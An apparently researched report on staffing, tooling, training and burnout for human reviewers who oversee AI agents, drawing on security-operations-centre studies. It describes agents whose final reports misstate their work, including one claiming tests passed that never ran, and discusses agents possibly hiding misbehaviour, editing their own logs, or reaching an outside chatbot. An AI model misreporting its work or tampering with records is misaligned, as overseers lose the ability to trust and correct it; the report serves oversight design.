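Context varies too much for a vendor to supply it. One SOC investigated a customer whose network had gone quiet on a Friday, then realised that the customer had a different working week. An agent that deletes a thousand files on the last day of the month may be doing a routine clean-up, and only the team that owns the files can add that fact to the monitor's settings.

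### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer needs to see what the user asked for, what the agent did, what state it left the environment in, and who owns whatever it affected. These facts should be on one screen, because reviewers with a long queue will not open five systems to collect them.

Reviewers should see the request in the user's own words, along with any later instructions. The log of the agent's actions should come from the software that carried them out. Even the log can be wrong, so reviewers should also see the affected file, database or web page before and after the agent changed it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a participant used an agent to order food. The log listed three items in the shopping cart and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

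The screen should also include what the agent failed to find. In the same study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The order of information matters as well. The researchers had 12 people check finished tasks using three experimental displays. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary that cited evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The group was small and each display came with different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But several people who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. It is probably better to show the request, the result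 and the assumptions first, with the steps available underneath.

Reviewers can settle some cases immediately if they can see the owner's name. In the earlier example of the agent that tried to cancel a job on a shared cluster, a reviewer who saw a colleague's name beside the job would know that something was wrong. Corp-II's tickets automatically gathered information about each incident, and a flag could include the owner's contact details in the same way.

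The agent's written reasoning may also help, but reviewers should not depend on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A misbehaving agent might also try to change what the reviewer sees. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that companies should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display its activity as critical to security. He considers current agents fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence. At a minimum, an agent should not have permission to edit its own log.

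Good information does not guarantee a good verdict. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* found evidence of a defect and misinterpreted it.

### Summaries written by AI

Reviewers with hundreds of long records to read will want summaries. The most convenient summary is often the agent's own report, which is a poor basis for review. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' final reports with their action logs in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

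Some of this loss is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The errors in the reports are more worrying. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the abandoned plan instead of what it had done. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had searched the test files and never run them. Reviewers can't rely on an incomplete report as a warning sign either, because reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

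The researchers used an AI model to help match claims to actions. A check by hand showed that the model counted too many actions as mentioned, so the true share is probably even lower. All the sessions involved coding, so reports on other kinds of work may differ.

A summary written by a separate model, as in Anthropic's monitoring, at least does not come from the agent under review, but reviewers can still rely on it too much. QRadar Advisor wrote a short paragraph about each incident, and one analyst in *Bringing the Security Analyst into the Loop* said there was no reason to click "Investigate" if the tool reported finding nothing. The software has then in effect closed the case, even if the records name a human reviewer.

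Reviewers can safely use summaries to decide which records to open first. But before they dismiss a serious flag, they should look at the flagged action itself and the state of whatever it affected. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the agent's plan, log and report together. They also suggest marking any claim of success that no logged action verified. Marking these claims would have exposed the tests that never ran.

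Summaries may save less time than they seem to. At five seconds per action, a reviewer could skim the full list of actions for a median session in about five minutes. Summaries save much more time on very long sessions, but the summarising model also has more to leave out. A company can measure the effect of these omissions by having one reviewer judge a random set of cases from the summaries and another judge the same cases from the full records. Where their verdicts differ, the team can see what the summaries omitted and change the instructions for writing them.

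### The power to pause and undo

Some SOC analysts can see an attack but can't stop it. A lead analyst at an outside provider told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team notified customers but had no authority to shut down communications. A manager in Kokulu and colleagues' study had a device that detected many incidents in his network but couldn't block them, because his superiors had not approved the money to install it in the path of the traffic.

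A company can lose hours after a reviewer has opened a case, as an incident at OpenAI shows. An agent had found a way to reach an outside chatbot. According to the company's report, which Rein cites, the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Another two and a half hours passed before somebody stopped the run. Whatever caused that delay, a larger review team could have saved at most the three minutes between the flag and the start of the review.

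Every reviewer on duty should be able to pause an agent without asking anyone, because a mistaken pause usually causes only a short delay, while somebody may lose their data if the reviewer has to wait for permission. Pausing an agent should also pause any other agents it has started and suspend the passwords they use. Ending a job for good or restoring old data can itself do damage, so the reviewer should first consult the owner or a second reviewer. Owners of jobs that are dangerous to interrupt should mark them in advance and name somebody the reviewer can call.

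Reviewers also need more choices than "approve" and "reject". Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. They also wanted to go back to a faulty step, correct it and let the agent continue from there. Intervening this way would take much less effort, because the reviewer would keep the work the agent had done properly.

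Restoring an earlier state does not undo consequences elsewhere, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists external impact as a separate problem. A reviewer can recover an old version of a file but cannot take back an email that a customer has already read. When a reviewer pauses an agent, the screen should list the messages the agent has sent, the payments it has made and the data it has copied elsewhere, because a person will have to deal with each separately.

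Workers who supervise their own agents can already stop them, but they may have no authority over a colleague's database that an agent has damaged. They need the owner's contact details and a team to call, as dedicated reviewers do.

If executives promise that a person can always intervene, the team should test the pause button before an emergency. It can start a harmless agent, pause it and time how long all activity takes to stop. A script that the agent started on another machine may keep running even though the screen shows the agent as paused.

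## Hiring and training reviewers

A reviewer with good tools still has to know where to look and when to be suspicious. SOC analysts learn this mostly from colleagues and from the work itself, and they have trouble explaining it to newcomers. In the Corp-I case described earlier, the operations manager asked for a search of neighbouring machines, which Sundaramurthy and colleagues attribute to a hunch. A newcomer could have handled the original alert correctly and still missed the other machines.

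According to Jisc's *an anthropologist learns about incident response* (2014), people learn incident response by doing it, once they are past the basics. Responders talk freely about it only to people who have shown they have something to offer the team.

The students who took jobs in SOCs earned that trust through their work. *Capturing Tacit Knowledge in Security Operation Centers* (Cho, Happa and Creese, 2020) summarises how the students captured some of what the analysts knew. A fieldworker learned the job as an apprentice, questioned and reconstructed what the analysts did, and built a tool from the result. Discussing the tool with the analysts could then bring out more of what they knew. The fieldworkers also used this kind of knowledge to design a framework that detects phishing emails in near real time.

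Few companies will repeat fieldwork that took years, but they could do a shorter version by having the people who build the review tools and write the training spend a few weeks reviewing flags.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

If analysts can't describe their skill, the reasons they write down may be unreliable. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* with 12 employees of a European SOC. Each person got six cases built from real alarms the SOC had received some weeks earlier. The employees had 30 minutes, their usual tools and a sheet of key information. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words.

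They made the right decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%. Only 22 of those 60 decisions came with a correct explanation. Another 35 had a wrong or vague one, and three had none.

The gap between correct verdicts and valid reasons was widest in a case where developers had triggered an alarm with traffic that a firewall rule explicitly allowed. Eleven of the 12 employees correctly dismissed the alarm, but only one gave a valid reason, "developer test". Another wrote "download Ubuntu", which was not exactly wrong but did not justify the verdict, because this SOC normally treats such downloads as suspicious. In other cases, people copied the name of the alert or repeated the security tool's verdict. One employee, who finished in 18 minutes, wrote "action was prevented, it is OK".

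Neither confidence nor experience predicted good explanations. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, and another who rated their own SOC skills as low gave several good ones. The three best performers had worked in IT support, networks and software development. They all compared several fields in the logs, checked them against the SOC's list of equipment and searched for related events. Many participants complained that information was missing, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the equipment list.

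The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers classed four of the six cases as false positives. An employee who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. The researchers are also inconsistent about one of those four, a flood of Windows connectivity checks, which they call a true alarm in a footnote.

However, the employees may understand their work better than their explanations suggest. They had about five minutes per case and could not talk to each other, though 92% said they normally consult colleagues when unsure. None had been a SOC analyst for more than three years. The marking was also strict, and one of the three markers initially rejected even "developer test" as too vague. Moosmann and colleagues accept that some participants may have known the reason but expressed it badly, and they do not claim that other SOCs would get the same result.

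The pattern also appears outside SOCs. Cho and colleagues describe an older study of nurses who handled emergency calls. The nurses acted appropriately but often explained their actions inaccurately, even when researchers asked them straight after the call.

### What recorded reasons are good for

A company may require reviewers to give a reason for each verdict so that an auditor can check it later. If its reviewers resemble these analysts, many of the reasons will be wrong even when the verdict is right. An auditor who reads only the reasons could then rate the team too high or too low.

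The company could more usefully ask reviewers for the fact that settled the case and where they found it. For a harmless force-push, the entry might say that only this user has ever added work to the branch and that the team allows people to rewrite their own branches, with a link to each record. A second reviewer could check that in a minute. The review tool can also log which records the reviewer opened, so the company doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. A full written explanation takes longer, so the company should reserve it for serious flags and for cases that pass to another person.

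Unreliable explanations are a bigger problem if the company uses them to train its monitor. At the rates in this study, a sixth of the verdicts would be wrong or missing, and more than half of the correct ones would come with a poor explanation or none. A model trained on those explanations might classify an action as harmless because something blocked it, even though an agent's failed attempts still need a response. The company should train the monitor on verdicts that a second reviewer or later events have confirmed, and use an explanation only after somebody has checked it against the record.

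### Playbooks and structured procedures

Cho and colleagues interviewed ten people, most of them experienced, from SOCs at six organisations in the United Kingdom. More than half said that analysts generally outgrow playbooks and other reference material within months. One called playbooks rather obsolete because they cover only threats that somebody has already seen.

Reference material also becomes less reliable when many people can edit it and nobody is responsible for it. Staff and contractors create duplicate entries or lose information. One interviewee suggested giving each manager a section to look after and requiring their approval for any changes to it. The material is still valuable to newcomers, and to night staff who have no manager to ask.

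A very detailed playbook can leave the analyst with nothing to decide. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) notes that some outside providers use playbooks that amount to automation rules, which reduces the Tier 1 analyst to an automaton. If a company can specify every step and decision for one kind of agent flag, it should let software handle flags of that kind. Playbooks are better suited to the steps after the verdict, such as pausing an agent, calling the right people and restoring a file. Even these playbooks need checking whenever the company gives its agents a new model or new tools.

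Kersten and colleagues tested a procedure that lists what analysts should find out but leaves the decision to them. Its 13 steps are grouped into four stages. The analyst first checks whether the alert is relevant, for example by asking how specific the rule is and whether the SOC has agreed to monitor the machine. The analyst then looks for earlier and related alerts, gathers context about the machine and its traffic, and finally looks for evidence that an attack took place and succeeded.

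The researchers tried the procedure on ten newly hired Tier 1 analysts, all student interns, at a commercial SOC in the Netherlands. Five learned the procedure, and the other five had only the standard training. Each analyst judged 80 alerts from a pool of 200. Real attacks are rare, so the researchers added recorded malware traffic to produce 22 of the alerts. They scored the answers on 50 alerts that a more senior analyst had labelled.

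| Scored judgements | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts worth escalating | 39 of 44 correct (89%) | 29 of 44 correct (66%) |
| Alerts to dismiss | 53 of 56 correct (95%) | 53 of 56 correct (95%) |
| All | 92 of 100 correct | 82 of 100 correct |

All of the improvement came from alerts that should have been escalated. Analysts without the procedure often dismissed an alert after checking a single fact. One ignored signs of a botnet because the connection contained only ten packets, which was "below 50". That threshold was meant for a different kind of attack, and the analyst had apparently taken it for a general rule. The procedure also seems to have helped the weakest analysts most, since individual scores ranged from 90% to 95% with it and from 70% to 90% without it.

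The experiment has some weaknesses. The first five interns to arrive learned the procedure and the next five formed the comparison group, so a difference between the two intakes could explain part of the gap. The senior analyst who labelled the alerts appears to have drafted the procedure too, so the trained group may partly have learned to agree with that analyst. The researchers also did not measure whether the procedure took longer. Moosmann and colleagues summarise a later exercise in which Kersten's group assessed an investigation tool with four analysts. The analysts judged 36 of 40 alerts correctly and took a median of ten minutes per alert, though having to think aloud probably slowed them down.

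The same four stages would suit agent flags. A reviewer looking at a force-push would first check which rule raised the flag and whether the agent was taking part in an authorised test. The reviewer would next look for other flags from the same session, then find out what the user had asked for and who else used the branch. Finally, the reviewer would compare the branch before and after the force-push. A company can test this procedure with little effort by giving it to half of its new reviewers, chosen at random, and timing both groups.

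### Apprenticeship and simulated cases

New analysts at Corp-I began by studying on their own, with practical tasks on subjects such as network protocols. They then watched experienced analysts for a few weeks and asked questions, after which the experienced analysts watched them work. Sundaramurthy and colleagues call this double shadowing. The whole process took at least two months. Newcomers at Corp-II watched a senior analyst for only a few days, then took simple tickets alone and harder ones as they improved.

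Newcomers benefit from watching others work only for a while. Staff at the university SOC found it ineffective to have newcomers take notes while somebody else worked, because they soon lost interest. One of Cho and colleagues' interviewees said much the same, and thought analysts began to understand the work only when they examined the data themselves.

Apprentices can also pick up their teachers' bad habits. In Kersten and colleagues' experiment, analysts had seen so many false positives from one family of alerts that they expected another, and two of them dismissed a real sign of an attack. Another analyst, who was following a procedure, said such alerts were "never interesting for us" but escalated this one because of the other evidence. A team that trains by apprenticeship should therefore also teach a written procedure.

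Simulated cases let trainees practise on events that seldom happen. *Tools Make Me Snore* describes a mock SOC that Hahn, Cherry and colleagues built for university students. SOC staff had told them that critical thinking lasts but skill with a particular tool does not, because tools and attacks change and each company has its own systems. The researchers therefore attacked a small network of their own, extracted the logs and presented them in a form that needed no specialist software.

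Each session lasted about three hours. After a short introduction to the technology, students received a ticket describing the incident, a diagram of the network and a list of employees. They had to ask for anything else and say why they wanted it. The researchers walked around asking students about their reasoning and explained one possible solution at the end.

Seven of the 16 students in three sessions worked out the full scope of the attack. Many did not know where to start, and some found the phishing link that began the attack but went no further. The students said the exercise challenged them more than ordinary classes. The researchers did not test them before and after or compare them with an untrained group, so the sessions show that such training is practical but not whether it improves later work.

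A company can make similar cases for agent reviewers by giving an agent a task in an isolated copy of the company's systems and arranging for something to go wrong. The trainee would start with only the flag and the user's request, and would have to ask for any other information. The instructor should always reveal what happened, because reviewers who wrongly dismiss a flag in ordinary work may never find out, and can repeat the mistake for years. Once trainees have finished with a case, the company can adapt it as a seeded test, a known bad case placed secretly in the review stream.

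Simulated cases contain only the faults their designers thought of, so trainers should mix in real incidents. They should also include plenty of harmless sessions, or trainees will learn to expect a fault in every session.

### The shrinking supply of experienced people

Apprenticeship needs experienced staff, whom SOCs have traditionally developed from Tier 1 analysts. At Corp-I, a Tier 1 analyst who did well for two years could move into incident management or engineering. AI now does much of the repetitive analysis that Tier 1 analysts learned from.

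SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) presents a survey of 947 security leaders and human resources staff. Among organisations whose security roles had changed, 32% reported reductions in SOC and security analyst jobs, more than for any other role. Only 16% reported that AI had reduced their headcount. SC Media (2026) adds that the reductions can include hiring freezes, which shut out newcomers without anyone losing a job.

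Employers in the survey were hiring experienced people to meet immediate needs. Only 4% found entry-level posts the hardest to fill, while 27% said this of jobs requiring at least 15 years' experience. James Lyne, the chief executive of SANS, warned that the industry will lack senior staff if too few people learn the foundations now. His reasoning is sound, although SANS sells security training and so has an interest in this message.

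The junior jobs that remain are changing too. The SANS workforce report (2026) describes a shift from manual analysis towards overseeing and validating AI's work. Newcomers may therefore have to judge an AI's analysis before they have done any themselves.

It is often unclear who checks this work. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Most of the others used them individually, without consistent validation. Crowley warns of confident, well-formatted output that nobody has the expertise to challenge. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, by Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, proposes making supervision of AI agents a separate SOC function. Their design would turn some SOC analysts into agent reviewers, so the two jobs would compete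 for the same people.

Companies that oversee agents start with even fewer veterans, because the work is new. They also have few serious cases to teach from, as Anthropic found when it assembled real examples to test its monitor. A reviewer could easily work for a year without seeing the kind of case they were hired to catch.

A company can replace some of the lost practice by giving trainees flags that its software would normally discard. Reviewing fifteen a day, at ten minutes each, would take two and a half hours. Trainees would learn what ordinary agent behaviour looks like, which reviewers who see only the flags the software keeps may never learn. Their verdicts would also help the company check whether the software is discarding real cases. Trainees will miss things, so an experienced reviewer should recheck some of their verdicts.

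### Whom to hire

Some of Cho and colleagues' interviewees were happy to train new graduates, while others would take only people with at least two years in IT. Most thought an analyst did not need an IT background, although eight of the ten had one themselves. They put more weight on curiosity and the ability to connect separate events, such as similar attacks on offices in two countries. One pointed out that system administrators adapt easily because they already know networks and operating systems.

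System administrators and software developers are a sensible first choice for a dedicated team that reviews coding agents, since they can tell what a command will do and how to reverse it. Former SOC analysts know how to work through a queue and when to escalate, and their knowledge of how attackers behave helps with prompt injection. If agents pay invoices or settle insurance claims, the team also needs people who have done that work, because a wrong payment may show no technical error. A company worried about misaligned models should have someone who studies model behaviour available for difficult cases, but that person need not read routine flags.

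Workers who supervise their own agents already have their jobs, so the employer can't choose them for their skill at reviewing. They know what they want done but may not understand how the agent is doing it. An accountant whose agent writes database commands should learn to tell a command that reads records from one that deletes them. Until then, the agent should have read-only access to the database.

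In Moosmann and colleagues' small study, neither confidence nor years of experience was a good indicator of how well people explained their decisions. Certifications were the most common way of validating skills in the SANS survey, but they will be a poor guide to skill at agent review while the job is so new. An employer will learn more by giving applicants a recorded agent session with a hidden fault and letting them request further records. Good candidates will check a second source before they decide, and can point to the evidence that convinced them.

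### A first-year plan

The plan below is for a dedicated reviewer. It combines Corp-I's double shadowing with a structured procedure and simulated cases. The durations are estimates, and an employer should adjust them once it has trained a few people.

| Period | Main work | Ready to move on when the trainee can |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | Get access, learn what the organisation permits, and use its agents for ordinary tasks | Find the owner of a resource and pause a test agent |
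| Weeks 3–5 | Learn the review procedure on simulated and past cases, and watch an experienced reviewer | Name the evidence that settles a case |
| Weeks 6–9 | Review live flags while an experienced reviewer watches | Work without correction on routine flags |
| Months 3–6 | Review routine flags alone, with a colleague rechecking a sample, and read some discarded flags | Reach verdicts that hold up when rechecked |
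| Months 7–12 | Take serious flags, spend several weeks with the people who maintain the monitor, and write a new training case | Train the next newcomer |

New reviewers should use agents themselves, because once they have seen an agent misread their instructions, they will recognise the same mistake in another person's session. The weeks trainees spend with the monitor's maintainers are a rotation of the kind SANS recommends, and may also help morale by teaching them a new skill.

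Trainees will probably escalate too much at first. When Cho and colleagues described hypothetical attacks, the less experienced interviewees quickly said they would take them to senior management and seemed to have no consistent threshold for doing so. A manager who criticises unnecessary escalations in the first few months will teach people to keep their doubts to themselves. It is better to go through those cases with the trainee and work out what they could have checked first.

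Reviewers should continue to practise explaining their decisions after the first year. Moosmann and colleagues recommend regular exercises like their own, in which analysts explain their decisions about alarms. A review team could do this for half an hour a week, using one case whose cause it already knows. Each person would write down a verdict and the deciding evidence before anyone spoke, so that the most senior reviewer's opinion did not influence the rest.

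A company's first reviewers will have no experienced reviewers to watch. The company could pair a developer with a former SOC analyst and have them review the same flags separately, then compare verdicts. Their disagreements would show where the procedure is unclear, and the cases they settle could become the first training material.

Employers should include training time in the headcount. If a quarter of a 27-person team leaves each year, about seven newcomers will each need nine weeks of training before they can work alone. Those 63 weeks of pay are more than one full-time employee's for the year, not counting the hours colleagues spend watching them. A team without spare staff will be tempted to put trainees on live flags early whenever the queue grows.

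## Preventing boredom and burnout

A reviewer who quits soon after nine weeks of training costs the company money. One who stays but stops reading flags properly may do more harm, because nobody knows to replace them. Both problems occur in SOCs, where Sundaramurthy and colleagues report that burnout leads analysts to make poor judgements and often to leave. Psychologists usually describe burnout as a lasting response to stress at work that combines exhaustion, cynicism and a feeling of achieving little.

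The fieldworkers found boredom where they had expected urgency. Sundaramurthy and colleagues describe a room in which a wall of screens shows attacks around the world while about a dozen analysts sit silently at their computers. One of them is Adam, a composite analyst. He sends a machine to have its software reinstalled because that is the next step in the run-book, and feels guilty that he can't try something better. He then handles about 20 more events without changing his expression. Four hours into his shift, he needs a triple espresso and a joke with a colleague to keep going. An unusual alert restores his energy, but he loses it again when his tools fail.

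Adam closes the easy events and escalates the hard ones, so he doesn't obviously have too much to do, but almost none of the work requires him to think.

### The human capital model

Sundaramurthy and colleagues explain burnout with a human capital model. "Human capital" is a term from economics for people's education and training, viewed as a resource. The model has four factors, each of which affects the next.

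The cycle starts with skills, because managers give privileges to analysts they trust to be careful. In the model, empowerment means having these privileges. Empowered analysts can be creative, which here means handling situations unlike any they have met before. Analysts who must always follow the written procedure cannot do this. Creative work leads to growth, since analysts learn from unfamiliar incidents and get a sense of purpose from solving them. Growth adds to their skills, which gives the manager a reason to trust them with more.

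The same links can also form a vicious circle. According to a blog post by Microsoft, which has applied the model in its own SOC, this often begins when managers with limited budgets fill many posts with junior people, then hesitate to let them make decisions. The analysts follow procedures all day and learn little, so their skills stay low and the managers' caution looks justified. Everyone has behaved sensibly, but the analysts come to feel that they are achieving nothing, and the repetition wears them out. Playbooks can have the same effect if experienced analysts are not allowed to question them.

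A manager can reverse the cycle by trusting people slightly before they have fully earned it. Sundaramurthy and colleagues suggest giving less-skilled analysts more freedom in small steps and, after a few successful rounds, granting them the privileges they were once denied. Microsoft recommends looking for low-risk chances for Tier 1 analysts to think beyond set procedures, and accepting that they will sometimes make mistakes. In agent review, a new reviewer could start by deciding alone on flags about recoverable files, and later move on to flags about live databases. Even skilled and trusted people get bored eventually, so they also need new problems.

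Sundaramurthy and colleagues found that SOCs use career progression to cope with burnout, but that this treats only the symptoms. Promoting an analyst out of a dull job does not change the job for the next analyst.

The model is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers checked it against field notes from a university, which showed that it can describe a second workplace. But nobody gave some analysts more freedom and compared them with the rest, so the check doesn't show that more freedom would reduce burnout. Microsoft credits the approach with a "high-performing culture" but publishes no before-and-after figures, and the same post promotes its security products.

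### Why managers count tickets

Sundaramurthy and colleagues attribute managers' tolerance of the downward cycle, which harms everyone, to a conflict in the purpose of a SOC. It has to protect the organisation and also convince senior executives that it is worth its budget. Managers can't easily show executives the attacks that never happened, but they can easily count closed tickets, so they ask analysts to close a certain number a day, or to work on projects that management considers important.

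The numbers affect next year's budget, while the benefits of an analyst's skills take much longer to appear. A manager under pressure therefore tends to focus on the numbers and neglect the rest. Analysts then have to choose between what the researchers call the right thing and the required thing. If Adam spends an hour on a puzzling alert, for example, his count does not rise during that time.

Agent review teams could face a worse version of this conflict. Serious cases are so rare that a good team may have nothing dramatic to report for months, yet executives, customers or regulators may want proof that people are overseeing the agents. The number of transcripts read is the easiest proof to produce, but it is weak evidence of how well anyone read them. Microsoft suggests making managers, not analysts, responsible for connecting metrics to budgets. This is sensible but gives limited protection,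 since reviewers will soon notice if their manager's budget depends on how many flags they close.

### Overload and monotony

Later research puts workload, which is not one of the model's four factors, near the top of the factors associated with burnout. *Burnout in Cybersecurity Incident Responders* (Nepal, Hernandez and colleagues, 2024) studied 35 responders, combining their own accounts of their jobs with data on their digital activity, such as email and meetings. Of the 35, 19 were burned out. Burnout was associated with a heavier workload, limited control, poor teamwork and too little recognition. Thimmaraju's summary of the study adds changing priorities and a lack of clear goals and feedback. Those affected often worked more than 40 hours a week, slept badly and did more work with colleagues after hours.

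Limited control fits the human capital model well, and missing recognition would make people doubt that their work matters. Long hours and bad sleep suggest a different problem from Adam's, perhaps because the jobs differ. Incident responders deal with the emergencies that Tier 1 escalates, often at unpredictable times, while Adam handles the rest. The study also can't establish cause and effect. Burned-out people may sleep badly because of work, or struggle at work because they sleep badly, and those who struggle may need more meetings to get through the same tasks.

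A company trying to reduce burnout needs to know whether the cause is overload or monotony, because hiring more people would reduce each person's workload but leave the work just as dull. False positives could contribute in either way, since checking a thousand of them is both a lot of work and tedious. In its summary of earlier research, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) lists their volume among the causes of burnout, along with workload and weak support from management, but it does not separate the effects of overload and monotony.

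Thimmaraju tries to combine the explanations using flow theory, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's account of complete absorption in a task. People are most absorbed when a task slightly exceeds their skill. They become anxious when it is far too hard and bored when it is far too easy. The same analyst could be anxious in the first months and bored two years later. Thimmaraju argues that either mismatch can lead to burnout if it persists, and that employers can prevent some burnout by describing jobs accurately when they hire.

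This is a useful way to think about a role, but Thimmaraju and his co-authors acknowledge that their hypothesis still needs testing. Their data are 106 job advertisements from late 2024, only 17 of them for SOC analysts, and one researcher did all the coding. Only 6.6% of the advertisements mentioned an ability to keep learning. Advertisements also can't show whether anyone was bored or anxious. Flow theory is hard to refute unless researchers measure skill and difficulty separately, because it can explain an overwhelmed analyst as easily as a bored one.

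Security staff's posts to each other provide better evidence. For *Cyber Exodus*, Mehjabin, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 354,861 posts written between January 2018 and April 2026 in five Reddit communities for security and IT staff. A simple program picked out posts about distress at work. An AI model then searched these for four symptoms from an established burnout questionnaire and found 12,237 posts with at least one. The last column below covers only posts with a single symptom.

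| Symptom | Complaints that often came with it | Posts that also mentioned leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Too few staff or resources, poor pay | 20.8% |
| Emotional impairment, such as outbursts of anger | Toxic culture, bad management | 11.7% |
| Cognitive impairment, such as trouble concentrating | Doubts about being able to learn the job | 7.9% |
| Mental distance, meaning indifference or cynicism | Disillusionment with the technology, conflict with the employer's values | 40.7% |

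Exhaustion was linked to almost every kind of complaint about working conditions. Mental distance from work had no detectable link with a shortage of staff or resources, yet people who expressed it were about twice as likely to mention leaving as people who were only exhausted. This suggests that overload and loss of meaning are separate problems, and that hiring more people would do little for those who have stopped caring about their work.

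The link between mental distance and disillusionment may look stronger than it is, because a post could get both labels for a single sentence such as "none of it matters". Two trained people who checked 100 posts disagreed fairly often about which ones showed mental distance. About three quarters of the posts came from a community for system administrators, and the researchers could not see who left a job.

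The researchers also tested whether emergencies drive burnout by comparing weekly counts of severe software vulnerabilities with later posts. Nearly all the tests showed no significant link, and the researchers attributed the one exception to chance. Sudden crises may therefore matter less than lasting conditions, though a weekly comparison would miss exhaustion that builds up over months.

None of these studies shows how common burnout is. The most widely quoted figures come from companies that sell security products, and many of these companies promise to lighten the workload. Thimmaraju cites a survey by the automation company Tines in which 71% of SOC analysts reported burnout. He also cites one by the security company Devo in which 83% of respondents said that burnout had led them or somebody in their department to make an error that resulted in a breach, but ten colleagues could all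 be reporting the same error. Sophos' *The Human Cost of Vigilance* (2025) puts the figure at 76%, but the question covered "cyber fatigue or burnout", so people who were merely tired could answer yes.

Academic surveys can be just as fragile. *Human Performance in Security Operations*, by Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn, used validated questionnaires but had only 19 respondents, 18 of them chief information security officers. All the questions were optional, and about seven people answered each burnout question. The paper reports that roughly 35% were burned out, or more than 85% if people who skipped too many questions are left out. Respondents were often exhausted but also found their work absorbing, which again suggests that tiredness and boredom are different. Of the nine questions about absorption, the one on feeling in control scored lowest.

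### What agent reviewers are likely to face

No study described here measured burnout among people who review agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most research on human oversight of AI either tests people on artificial tasks or is conceptual. Predictions about burnout among reviewers therefore have to start from the causes found in SOCs.

A dedicated reviewer at an AI company is unlikely to have too much to read. At Anthropic and OpenAI, about 50 cases a week reach people, or little more than a day's work at ten minutes each. Monotony is a greater risk in a large team that reads flags full time. In the earlier example of 27 reviewers, each would read about 150 flags a week and see a dangerous action roughly once every three weeks.

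Such a reviewer may also doubt that the work matters. Correctly dismissing a flag has no visible result, and a reviewer who escalates one may never hear what happened. People who took the job because they worry about AI could be particularly disillusioned if the company ignores what they find. In the Reddit posts, this kind of conflict over values often accompanied mental distance.

Isolation could add to these problems. Reviewers read their colleagues' sessions and often can't talk about them outside the team. If a company has only one reviewer on at night, that reviewer has nobody to chat with. Nepal and colleagues found a link between poor teamwork and burnout even among people who worked together on incidents.

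Reviewers can still be overloaded in small companies and during emergencies. A reviewer on call may sleep badly and work after hours, like the burned-out responders in that study. OSDFIR's *About Burnout in Cybersecurity* (2024), written by practitioners, describes the frustration of finishing a long case and knowing another is already in the queue.

A worker who has to answer approval prompts all day has a job as repetitive as a Tier 1 analyst's, but without the prospect of promotion. They have the authority that Adam lacked, but approving commands teaches them little. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeated requests can make review reflexive, and people may then disengage and eventually lose the skills they need for it. This resembles the human capital model's downward cycle, except that the worker starts with the skills. The best remedy is to let a monitor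 handle routine prompts, since even a well-rested worker would find them pointless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that they can still judge it.

### Comparing the remedies

There is little research on preventing burnout in cybersecurity, as both *A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession* (2025) and *Exploring Mitigative Strategies to Prevent Burnout in Cybersecurity* point out. With too few trials to show which remedy works best, a company has to work out what is causing the problem and choose a remedy that addresses it.

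Letting reviewers change the rules has the broadest support, though all the evidence is indirect. Lack of control comes up in the fieldwork, in Nepal and colleagues' study and in the small survey of security chiefs. Tier 1 analysts at Corp-I could request new rules as well as corrections to old ones. Agent reviewers should have the same right. The people who maintain the monitor should answer each request within a week or so and give a reason if they refuse, because without replies the right to make suggestions will soon feel like Adam's instruction to "document that". Experienced reviewers could make some changes themselves after testing them on past true cases.

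Feedback on outcomes is probably the easiest remedy to introduce. Once a week, somebody could tell the team what happened to the flags it escalated, as well as any harm it prevented and any cases it missed. If nobody acted on any of the flags, the company has a more serious problem than low morale. Unclear goals and missing feedback were among the factors in Nepal and colleagues' study, and in flow theory, clear goals and immediate feedback are both conditions for absorption. No trial with SOC analysts supports this remedy, but it takes so little effort that a company need not wait for one.

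There is one good example of giving analysts time to build tools, the incident portal described earlier. Sundaramurthy and colleagues credit it with relieving the conflict between satisfying the manager and doing interesting work, but they published no burnout scores from before and after the portal. They also found that such automation succeeds only when analysts regularly review their procedures together to find steps that waste time.

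Half a day a week for this would reduce each reviewer's reading time from 25 hours to 21. The 27-person team would then need five more people to cover the same flags, or no one extra if the new tools cut the average review from ten minutes to eight and a half. That seems achievable when much of a review consists of looking things up. However, managers will undo the benefit if they fill the time saved on tedious tasks with more flags.

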